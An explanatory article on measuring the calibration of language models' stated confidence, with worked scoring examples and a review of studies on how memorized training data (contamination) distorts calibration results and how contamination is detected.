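# How memorized answers distort tests of AI calibration

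## What calibration is and how a track record tests it

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. Claims made at 80% confidence should come true 80% of the time. The standard applies equally to people and to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which will give a confidence percentage for almost any answer. A single answer can't show whether that percentage is reliable, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% claims are false 20% of the time. Testing calibration therefore requires a track record, which is a set of past answers, each with a stated confidence and a grade. Track records have a particular weakness for language models, because the answers may have been in their training data.

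If a model tells a mathematician that it has a 90% chance of settling an open conjecture, its record on similar forecasts helps show how far to trust that figure. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports such a record. On August 12, 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, with a probability for each. By September 1 it had attempted them all. The researchers dropped 13 that already had solutions or lacked a sound statement. On the remaining 87, the model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%) and failed on the one conjecture it had rated at 90%.

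That one failure proves little, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses one time in ten at 90%. The rest of the record is stronger evidence of miscalibration, because the forecasts implied about 54 solutions and the model produced nine. The forecasts were still somewhat useful for ranking the problems. The model solved four of the 17 problems with a forecast of 75% or more (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). It makes sense for the mathematician to start with the 90% problem but expect no solution.

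### Three ways to get a confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, prompted models for a best guess "along with your confidence as a percentage". This works on any model, including those that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. But the number is generated text like the rest of the answer, and it often hardly varies. In one condition of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question-answering agents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers a confidence between 90 and 100. The average confidence for those answers was 98.5, and 83% of them were right.

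A second method calculates confidence from the model's internal probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time (a word or a piece of one), and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B can serve as the confidence in answer B. For longer answers, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, multiplied the token probabilities of each candidate answer, then divided each product by the sum of the products for all candidates. The result can depend on how an answer is worded. On one of their questions, about a character who had practiced for months for a driving exam, the correct answer "devoted" had a probability of 0.04 and its paraphrase "dedicated" 0.94. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided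 this problem by showing the model a proposed answer, asking whether it was true or false, and using the probability of "true" as the confidence.

The last method is to repeat the question. Wei and colleagues asked a model the same question 100 times, with some randomness in its output, and counted how often the most common answer came up. This method requires grouping replies that give the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had a second model reduce each reply to a short answer in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, and used the largest group's share of the replies as the first model's confidence.

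The methods can give different results for the same model. Wei and colleagues found that how often OpenAI's o1-preview gave an answer roughly matched how often that answer was correct, but the percentages it stated were too high. Nakkiran and colleagues used repetition to test models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found reliable calibration only in base models that answered directly. Base models have only been pretrained to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Calibration became unreliable after the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, or when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

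According to an explanation that is partly proved and partly conjectured, pretraining tends to make a model's confidence match its accuracy. Suppose that on certain questions a model gives its most common answer in 70% of runs, but this answer is right for only 60% of the questions. Shifting some probability away from that answer would improve the model's predictions of text, so pretraining tends to remove the gap. But the shift requires the model to have some estimate of its own answer before it starts writing, which is hard when the answer emerges only at the end of a long chain of reasoning. A calibration result therefore applies to a model only when it is questioned in a particular way.

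### Scoring a record by hand

To score a record, researchers usually sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share that proved right. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |mean confidence − share right|

The 87 conjectures make a small enough table to work through.

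| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast | Solved | Share solved | Gap | Gap × problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 20.05 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 10.80 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 9.31 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 3.60 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.90 |

The last column adds up to 44.66, and dividing by 87 gives an ECE of 0.513, as Khaitan and colleagues report. A reliability diagram plots the same table, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated points lie on the diagonal. All five points here fall below it, which means overconfidence at every confidence level in the table.

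The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if not. Lower is better. The failed 90% forecast scores 0.81, and would have scored 0.01 if it had succeeded. The model's score on the conjectures was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would always get by putting 50% on everything.

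The Brier score is also proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. If the true chance is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest at p = q. The logarithmic score, y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p), is proper too, but higher is better. The main difference is that the logarithmic penalty for a wrong forecast grows without limit as the forecast approaches 100%, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. The logarithmic penalty is 2.3 points at 90% and 4.6 at 99%.

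The Brier score mixes several things, and a standard piece of algebra separates them:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

Calibration error is the weighted average of the squared gaps in the table, here 0.267. Discrimination is the weighted average of the squared gaps between each bin's success rate and the overall rate of 10.3%, here only 0.010. Base-rate uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall success rate, so 0.103 × 0.897 = 0.093. Calibration error minus discrimination plus base-rate uncertainty is 0.350, which differs slightly from 0.351 because forecasts within a bin are not identical. Nearly all of the avoidable loss is miscalibration. Forecasting 10.3% on every problem would have scored 0.093, although nobody knew that rate in advance.

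The split matters when comparing scores. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and treated a lower Brier score as better calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and got 82.7% of its answers right. A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105 and got 70.5% right. The base-rate term is about 0.143 for the model and 0.208 for the volunteer, so the volunteer's confidence lowered the score by about 0.10 and the model's by only 0.04. Although their scores were nearly equal, the volunteer, who was just one person, was much better at telling which answers to doubt.

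*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with test sets that mix rare events and coin-flips. In a test with 50 questions of each kind, where the rare events happen 5% of the time, a forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin-flips gets a Brier score of about 0.125. Another forecaster with no skill on the rare events, who lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15, gets about 0.1, which counts as better.

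### The conclave

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with one question per cardinal asking whether he will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%, which is perfectly calibrated because one of the 100 is elected, but doesn't distinguish between the candidates. Another forecaster is more informative, giving 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95.

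| | 1% for everyone | 10% for five, 0.5% for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, one bin per forecast value | 0 | 0.0098 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |
| Logarithmic score (higher is better) | −0.056 | −0.032 |

The flat forecast has no calibration error because one success in 100 is exactly 1%. In the front-runner forecast, one of the five candidates given a 10% chance succeeded, a rate of 20%, and none of those given 0.5% did. Anyone who wanted to know about the next pope would still prefer the front-runner forecast, which also does better on both proper scores. Naming front-runners adds 0.0005 of calibration error but gains 0.0019 of discrimination.

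The second forecaster scores badly partly because that bin holds only five cardinals. At most one of them can win, so the bin's rate can be 0% or 20% but never the 10% needed for calibration. Over many conclaves, the same way of forecasting might prove well calibrated. The ECE in this example also depends heavily on how the forecasts are binned. Jiang and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, and the lowest covers forecasts up to and including 10%. Under their rule, all 100 forecasts share one bin, and the ECE drops from 0.0098 to 0.00025 even though the forecasts are the same.

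### Early results, and the assumption behind them

Early measurements of calibration in language models disagreed. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues found that T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated on question answering. Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and that calibration improved with model size. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included calibration curves. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that, on medical licensing questions, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5, at similar confidence. In 2024, Wei and colleagues released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and found that the models they tested on it consistently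 overstated their confidence. Developers have since largely stopped publishing calibration figures with their releases. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the reports on major models after GPT-4 and found no calibration metrics in any of them.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because each applies to particular questions, and a model can be calibrated on one set of questions but not on another. Using a track record to judge a model's next answer assumes that the new question resembles the graded ones in whatever made the model's confidence match its accuracy.

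A model can lose its calibration when the questions change, even slightly. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of a multiple-choice question with "none of the above", calibration got markedly worse. They also trained a 52-billion-parameter model to estimate, before answering, the probability that it knew the answer. After training on trivia questions alone, its estimates had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.151 on new trivia questions and 0.431 on LAMBADA, a test of completing passages from stories, where the model gave low estimates to nearly everything. Its good record on trivia did not predict this failure. Adding story completion and two other tasks to the training lowered the LAMBADA score to 0.108.

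How a test's questions are chosen also affects the calibration it measures. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. This favors questions that such models get wrong, and probably makes them look more overconfident than they are on everyday questions. In the conjecture study, the model picked its own problems and kept those it rated at 50% or more. Selecting high forecasts tends to select overestimates, so the ECE of 0.513 on that list can't be used to predict the ECE on a list drawn up by a mathematician.

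A language model's confidence may be right simply because the model had read the answer. Pretraining covers an enormous amount of text, 850 billion tokens for the models that Kadavath and colleagues studied in 2022. Developers report a training cutoff, the date after which this text is supposed to contain nothing, but these dates are unreliable. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training text. It does little harm when the test is meant to measure recall, as with much of SimpleQA, whose answers mostly have a source on Wikipedia. But it makes a track record less reliable as evidence about questions that no text has answered yet. To avoid contamination, ffrench-Constant and colleagues kept their 200 questions private, and Khaitan and colleagues chose open conjectures, which had no solution to recall.

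The problem is most acute when models forecast real events. The cleanest test is to ask about events that have not happened and wait for the outcomes, but as Paleka and colleagues note, that can take months or years. Researchers therefore often run a backtest, in which they pick a past date, called the as-of date, and ask the model to forecast later events whose outcomes are already known. For example, a researcher in 2026 might ask for the chance, as of September 2024, that Donald Trump would win that year's presidential election. A model with a training cutoff in the summer of 2024 and no access to later text would have to forecast the result, but a model trained on text from 2025 could recall it, and an answer of 97% would still be scored as an excellent forecast.

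## How remembered answers distort measured calibration

A calibration score that combines remembered answers with fresh judgments can greatly overstate or understate how well calibrated a model is on new questions, because only the fresh judgments resemble how the model answers those questions.

### How memory hides overconfidence

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with a stated confidence of 95% on each. It remembers 800 of the answers from training and gets 99% of those right, which makes 792. It has to work out the other 200 and gets 70% right, which makes 140. In total, 932 answers, or 93.2%, are correct. This is only 1.8 points below the stated confidence, so the model looks well calibrated. On new questions, where it has no answers to remember, its stated confidence will still be 95% but it will get only 70% right, a gap of 25 points.

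In general, if the model remembers a share m of the answers, then

measured gap = m × (gap on remembered answers) + (1 − m) × (gap on new answers)

where each gap is the stated confidence minus the share right. Here that gives 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 25 = 1.8. Most of the shrinkage is dilution: the new questions make up a fifth of the record, which cuts their 25 points to 5. The rest is cancellation, because the model is slightly underconfident about the answers it remembers, and this removes another 3.2 points. The ECE doesn't prevent the cancellation. It takes the absolute value of a gap only after averaging within a bin, and all 1,000 answers fall in the same bin. If the model remembered about 86% of the answers instead of 80%, the ECE would be zero.

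The Brier score has the same problem. It would be 0.064 for the whole record but 0.27 for the 200 judgments alone, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by answering 50% every time.

The example assumes the model is as confident about answers it has to work out as about answers it remembers. If its confidence fell to 70% on the new questions, there would be no hidden problem. But models often stay confident when they shouldn't. *MSQA* (2026), a test of factual questions from many languages and cultures, found that most models were right on only 20–50% of culturally unfamiliar questions when they stated more than 90% confidence.

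Any block of easy questions can hide overconfidence like this, whether or not the model remembers them. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on several sets of questions. GPT-4o got 964 of 995 science trivia questions right, with an average confidence of 92.0%. It got only 31 of 86 logic questions from the LSAT (the American law school admission test) right, with an average confidence of 85.6%. When the two sets are pooled, the model looks almost perfectly calibrated, with an average confidence of 91.4% and 92.0% of answers right, although the gap on the logic questions is nearly 50 points. People who ask a model trivia questions will keep asking some easy ones, but remembered questions can disappear entirely, because a model can't remember the answers to questions about next year's events.

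### How memory makes a model look too cautious

Now suppose the model states 80% confidence on all 1,000 questions. It gets 99% of the 800 remembered answers right, as before, but only 60% of the 200 new ones. In total it gets 912 answers right, or 91.2%, so it looks underconfident by 11.2 points even though it is overconfident by 20 points on new questions.

The measured gap depends heavily on the remembered share. In this table, positive numbers mean overconfidence.

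| Share of answers remembered | Gap when the model states 95% and gets 70% of new answers right | Gap when the model states 80% and gets 60% of new answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +25.0 | +20.0 |
| 20% | +19.2 | +12.2 |
| 50% | +10.5 | +0.5 |
| 80% | +1.8 | −11.2 |
| 100% | −4.0 | −19.0 |

In real test results, a model's stated confidence sometimes falls below its accuracy. On a set of science trivia questions, OpenAI's o3 stated an average confidence of 82.7% and was right 98.1% of the time. Michael and colleagues think the answers to these questions were especially likely to be in the training data, but the questions might also be easy for o3. On a set of life-expectancy questions, o3 stated an average confidence of 54.1% and was right 54.3% of the time, so a correction based on the trivia would have raised its confidence where no correction was needed.

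Remembered answers make measured overconfidence too low only if they raise accuracy more than they raise confidence. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) used a test from 2015 that is almost certainly in the training data of current models. It suggested that this contamination inflates confidence, which would make its findings of overconfidence conservative. But if memory inflated only confidence, the true overconfidence would be smaller than the measured figure. The study didn't measure memory's effect on either confidence or accuracy.

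### Correcting confidence with a contaminated record

Developers can use a track record to correct a model's confidence as well as to measure it. In the second example, the correction based on the record is to report 91% whenever the model's confidence is 80%. This almost removes the gap between confidence and accuracy on the recorded questions, but widens it from 20 points to 31 on new ones.

Computing a proper score, such as the Brier score, on the whole record doesn't reveal the problem. The correction improves the Brier score on the whole record from 0.093 to 0.080 but worsens it on the new questions from 0.28 to 0.34. Testing the correction on held-out questions doesn't reveal the problem either if they come from the same contaminated set.

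Temperature scaling is a common way to make such corrections. For a single probability p, it raises the odds p/(1 − p) to the power 1/T, where T is the "temperature". A temperature above 1 pulls confidence towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes it towards 0% or 100%. The developer picks the T that gives the best logarithmic score on a calibration set, then applies it to every later answer.

In the second example, 80% confidence means odds of 4 to 1. Matching the contaminated record means raising confidence to 91.2%, or about 10.4 to 1, so the best fit is T = 0.59. Matching the results on new questions means lowering it to 60%, or 1.5 to 1, which requires T = 3.4. In the first example, the contaminated record gives T = 1.12, which lowers 95% to 93.2%, but new questions require T = 3.5. The contaminated fit is therefore much too weak in the first example and changes confidence in the wrong direction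 in the second.

*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used temperature scaling as a baseline, fitting the temperature on validation questions from one task and applying it to both that task and others. This is a reasonable test of whether a correction carries over to other tasks, but it can't reveal the effect of memory if the model remembers answers from all of them.

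Conformal prediction takes a different approach. Instead of one answer with a probability, it gives a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits, such as 1 minus the model's probability for it.
2. Compute this score for the correct answer to every question in a calibration set.
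3. Find the threshold that about 90% of these scores fall below.
4. For a new question, include every candidate answer that scores below the threshold.

The method works even when the model's probabilities are poor, but only if the calibration and test questions are exchangeable. *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) states that shuffling the questions together must leave their joint probability distribution unchanged. Remembered calibration questions and new test questions are not exchangeable, because correct answers tend to fit much better when the model remembers them.

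With 1,000 calibration questions, the threshold is roughly the 900th-lowest score. If 792 of the 800 remembered answers score below it, only 108 of the 200 new answers do, so the sets will contain the right answer to a new question about 54% of the time instead of 90%. If the model remembered 90% or more of the calibration answers, this rate could in principle fall to zero.

Even without contamination, the 90% rate is an average over all questions. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) warns that results can be systematically worse on the cases where safety matters most, and describes a version of the method that guarantees the rate within chosen groups. A researcher could treat remembered and new questions as two groups, but would first have to know which questions the model remembers.

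Changing the dataset doesn't always reduce coverage much. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted a method on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and measured 89.7% coverage there and 88.4% on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. But SQuAD's passages also come from Wikipedia, so the model had probably seen both. The result is weak evidence about how coverage changes when moving from seen to unseen text.

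### What a model can remember

For example, a model's training data might include the question of whether Donald Trump would win the 2024 presidential election, taken from a forecasting site with its recorded answer. The data might instead lack that question but include news reports of the result. Or it might include neither, but contain thousands of other election questions from which the model learned how polls relate to results.

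These kinds of memory differ in how well they transfer to other questions. Verbatim recall may fail when someone rewords the question or reorders the options. Knowledge of the result still helps however the question is worded, so a statistical test for the question's exact text can miss it. Neither helps with forecasting the 2028 election, but familiarity with election questions does. That familiarity is a legitimate part of forecasting skill, and removing it from a test would make the test less realistic.

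Sometimes a test should measure whether a model knows a fact. The 200 private questions that ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote include 50 about single words in well-known books, such as the fifth word of chapter seven of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. A model can know the answer only by having read the book or looking it up, so the test isn't flawed if the book is in the training data. Another 50 questions are about things a model has almost no way to know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A well-calibrated model should recognize that it has nothing to recall for these questions.

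The harm from contamination depends on how the record will be used. Contamination does no harm if the model will remember the answers to future questions as often, and as well, as it remembered the test answers. This may be roughly true of a model that people use as a reference book, though the facts in popular tests probably appear online more often than the facts people ask about. If the first model in the table remembers 80% of the test answers but only 50% of the answers to its users' questions, its gap in use will be 10.5 points instead of 1.8.

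Researchers also can't assume that models remember a typical share of the answers. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) reports on models deliberately trained on test questions. The most intensive training raised accuracy by 1.9 to 78.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the test.

### What experiments have found

Very few studies have measured calibration on both seen and unseen questions. The ideal experiment would take two equally difficult sets of questions, confirm that a model remembers the answers to one set but not the other, and compute the calibration error for each. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done all of this.

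#### Life tables

LifeEval, a set of life-expectancy questions by Michael and colleagues, comes with an unusually detailed check for memory. Each question gives a person's sex and current minimum age. The model guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the correct probabilities from the US Social Security Administration's published life tables, which models may well have read.

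They searched all 8,261 responses from the 11 models for keywords that suggested awareness of the tables, and this flagged 75.6% of them. Many of these responses only mentioned life expectancy in general terms. The researchers therefore had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge every response. It found strong evidence of recall in 22.3%, weak evidence in 26.9%, and none in the remaining 4,188. The researchers then recomputed calibration on those 4,188. These are the results for six of the models:

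| Model | Responses with strong evidence of recall | ECE, all responses | ECE, no evidence of recall | Responses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.085 | 0.084 | 706 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.1% | 0.040 | 0.037 | 692 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.5% | 0.185 | 0.093 | 238 |
| o3 | 50.1% | 0.029 | 0.050 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.0% | 0.025 | 0.029 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 0.031 | 0.034 | 45 |

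For most models the ECE hardly changed, and overconfidence on the hardest questions remained, which is some evidence that memorization did not produce the main findings. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was fairly well calibrated on these questions, though it showed almost no sign of recalling the tables.

But the screening is weakest for the three models that relied most on the tables, because they have only 35 to 45 responses left. The judge also had only the models' short written reasoning, so it could not catch a model that used the tables without mentioning them. The judge was one of the 11 models tested, and it found strong evidence of table use in only two of its own 751 responses.

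The remaining questions also differ in difficulty from the full set. Llama 3.1 70B's average score rose from 53.5% to 66.3% after the screening, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 53.8% to 42.9%. Models in this study were more overconfident on harder questions, so Llama's ECE may have halved only because the remaining questions were easier for it.

#### Altered tasks

Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Mirage of Mastery*, argued that models mistake remembering an answer for being able to work it out. They asked four models to write difficult science, technology, engineering and medicine tasks that they could only just solve, and to confirm in a separate prompt that each task was feasible. They then made three altered versions of every task. For the first, another model replaced technical terms; for the second, Google Translate translated the instructions into German, Spanish or French; and for the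 third, a script shifted the numbers by about 15% and reordered lists. The model that had written the task then had to solve each altered version or call it infeasible.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified 46% of the altered tasks as infeasible, Mistral Large 58%, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 79% each. Kale and Nadadur called this percentage the MIRAGE score. They concluded that the models' original confidence came from memorized solutions.

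Other explanations fit the results at least as well. The models wrote tasks at the edge of what they thought they could do, where a small change in judgment can change the answer. Suppose a model calls any borderline task feasible half the time, at random. Only tasks that pass the check stay in the experiment, and the model then calls half of their altered versions infeasible. It would get a MIRAGE score of 50% without relying on memory.

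The changes may also have made the tasks harder or broken them. New terms may not match the data, and shifted numbers can violate a constraint, such as the rule that probabilities must add up to one. The translated instructions came with data in English. Kale and Nadadur checked 10% of the samples by hand, which would not catch every fault. The prompts also differed. The feasibility check called for a one-word verdict on "a simple task", while the final prompt also called for a solution.

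To separate memory from these explanations, Kale and Nadadur would have needed to run unaltered tasks through the final prompt and to test translation, new terms and new numbers one at a time. They would also have needed some evidence that the original tasks resembled training data more than the altered ones did. They report none of this. They also don't report whether the models could solve the altered tasks, and a model that can't solve a task is right to call it infeasible. The study shows that models' judgments of feasibility are unstable, but it doesn't measure calibration or establish that memory is the cause.

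#### Predicting how algorithms perform

Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026), in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, compared familiar and unfamiliar material more directly. They asked eight models to predict how well four algorithms would do at causal discovery, working out from data which variables influence which. The models gave a range for each of four performance measures, and 15.9% of the 1,664 ranges contained the average of 100 actual runs. Ranges drawn at random contained the average 36.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model to do better than that, with 39.4%.

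Nine of the 13 datasets were well-known benchmarks with many published results, and the other four were synthetic datasets the researchers generated. The models' ranges contained the true value 17.7% of the time on the benchmarks and 11.7% of the time on the synthetic datasets. We would expect this difference if the models partly remembered published results.

The size of the networks could also explain the difference. On synthetic data, the success rate fell from 20.3% for a network of 12 variables to 6.2% for one of 60. The models did better on the smallest synthetic network than on the average benchmark, and five of the nine benchmark networks have 11 variables or fewer. The models also gave ranges more than twice as wide on synthetic data (9.83 against 4.34 on average), which the researchers took as another sign of memory. But one of the four measures counts errors in the network, so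 it grows with the network's size. For the 12-variable synthetic network, the average width was only 2.55, narrower than the benchmark average.

Claude Opus 4.6 reversed the pattern, with 47% on synthetic data and 36% on benchmarks. Venkatesh and colleagues still suspect that memorization played a role, because Claude did worse on synthetic data with one heavily studied algorithm, LiNGAM. That comparison is 5 successes in 16 cases against 17 in 36, which is too few cases to support much. They acknowledge they can't rule out other explanations.

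#### Seen and unseen questions

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) came closer to a matched design. It took sentences from medical abstracts, half from The Pile, a known training dataset, and half from after 2024, and asked seven small, older models what kind of causal claim each sentence made. Accuracy was almost the same on both halves. Several models spread their probabilities across the answers differently on the two halves, but the one model that had not trained on The Pile did too, so exposure may not be the reason.

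The models were mostly guessing. They showed no preference for the original sentences over paraphrases, so they had apparently seen the sentences without memorizing them. The abstracts also did not contain the answers to the researchers' questions. The study reports expected calibration error (ECE) for each model overall, but not separately for seen and unseen sentences.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, compared models' accuracy, though not their calibration, on scientific advances from before and after their training cutoffs. They used 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026, and four of their six models had cutoffs with advances on both sides. On multiple-choice questions about how an advance would be achieved, these four were 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate after the cutoff, as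 one would expect if they remembered a little. But when guessing the month an advance would appear, all four scored better after the cutoff.

One likely reason is that the models seem to have remembered little, since even for advances before their cutoffs they were close to chance at judging whether a result would be achieved. Another is that they tended to guess dates that were too late, which produces smaller errors when the true dates are later. The advances before and after the cutoff are therefore not a matched comparison.

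*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports a much clearer effect of memory. Models had an average Brier score of 0.11 on forecasting questions from before their cutoffs and 0.24 on later ones, although human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard. But the Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, so these figures don't show how much of the difference is due to calibration.

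#### Memory and confidence on new questions

The training that creates memories may also increase a model's overconfidence on new questions, which the worked examples treat as fixed. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on math problems and compared it after three and ten passes through the data. Accuracy on new problems was about the same (75.6% and 76.4%), but the ECE rose from 0.145 to 0.204, and after ten passes most answers had a confidence above 90%. The study measured confidence as the average token probability over a whole solution, so some of the increase may reflect more rigid wording rather than more certainty about the answer.

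Wang and colleagues found a related effect when they varied how much of the additional training data a model already knew. Models trained on more familiar data were worse calibrated on test questions, including questions from other tasks. With familiar data, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising, whereas with unfamiliar data the two rose together.

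## Detecting that a model has seen the question or the outcome

To separate remembered answers from fresh judgments in a track record, researchers first have to detect the remembered ones. Most developers keep their training data secret, so researchers usually infer what a model has seen from its behavior. Their methods differ mainly in how much access to the model they need.

| Method | Access needed | Sign that the model has seen the test |
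|---|---|---|
| Overlap search | The training text, or an index of it | Long parts of the question appear word for word |
| Min-K% Prob | The model's probability for each token of a text | Even the least likely tokens are fairly probable |
| Ordering test | The probability of long sequences | The published order of the questions is more probable than shuffled orders |
| Completion and masked options | Only the model's replies | The model supplies text that was missing from the prompt |
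| Changed questions | Only the model's replies | Accuracy falls when the wording or numbers change |
| Peaked outputs | Many replies to the same question | The replies are nearly identical |
| Cut-off reasoning | Replies, ideally with control over how they begin | Without reasoning, the model does better on the original questions than on altered ones |

### Searching the training text

The most direct method is to look for the questions in the training text. Researchers split each question into overlapping runs of n words, called n-grams, and check which ones appear there. This requires a searchable training corpus, which the open OLMo-2 models have. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched it for documents from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. They searched only for 14-word passages that no earlier FOMC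 document contained, up to three per document, because the committee reuses whole sentences. They found a match for 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and for none released from 2023 on. The most recent document with a match was a statement from November 2, 2022, a year before the developer's reported training cutoff.

A search like this can miss a paraphrase or translation of a document. It can also find a match that is weak evidence that the model was trained on the document, such as a sentence quoted in a newspaper. Ordinary phrases also recur in unrelated documents. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on average, 32.5% of the 7-grams in Wikipedia articles that were not in The Pile still appeared in it. For GitHub code, the figure was 76.9%.

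When a model's training text is secret, searching the web is a rough substitute for searching that text. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, sampled nine questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test. They flagged a question if the top five search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's 8-grams. They flagged 13.8% of the questions, which shows that those questions are online but not that any model trained on the pages. The rates for single subjects, such as 66.7% for philosophy, are based on nine questions each.

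### Unusually predictable text

Membership inference means working out from a model's behavior whether a particular text was in its training data. Most such tests rely on the fact that training makes a text more probable to the model. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a widely used score, Min-K% Prob, which looks only at the tokens the model found least likely:

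Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) × sum of log p(token | preceding tokens), over the k% of tokens in x with the lowest probability

Here E is the number of tokens in that lowest k%, and Shi and colleagues set k to 20. For a ten-token sentence, the score is the average log probability of the two least likely tokens. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.04, the score is −3.9. If they are 0.2 and 0.3, it is −1.4, and the sentence is more likely to have been in the training data. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few surprising words, and training on a text makes its words less surprising.

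Researchers usually report how well such a score works as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.72 on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia articles that Shi and colleagues built. The set has 394 articles from before 2017 and 394 about events since the start of 2023, which the models could not have seen.

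*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that an unseen text made of common words also gets a high score. A revised score, Min-K%++, adjusts for this but needs the model's probabilities for its entire vocabulary, which companies generally don't provide.

A more serious problem is that WikiMIA's seen and unseen articles come from different years, so a test could separate them by topic and vocabulary without detecting membership. Duan and colleagues therefore tried five membership tests on models trained on The Pile, using seen and unseen texts from the same period. No test reached an AUC above 0.6 in any domain except GitHub code. On Wikipedia articles, Min-K% Prob scored 0.517 for the largest model (12 billion parameters). When the researchers replaced the unseen articles with ones from August 2023 or later, the AUC rose to 0.719, almost exactly what Shi and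 colleagues had reported. Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier experiment, so they don't claim that the difference in dates explains all of its success.

Researchers give two reasons why membership tests are weak on large models. First, pretraining typically passes over an enormous dataset about once, so a single text leaves little trace. The tests worked better on models that had made several passes through their data. Second, seen and unseen texts share many phrases. When the researchers kept only unseen medical articles that had little overlap with the seen ones, the AUC of Min-K% Prob, one such test, rose from 0.512 to 0.792, but the filtering also meant that the two groups were no longer the same kind of text.

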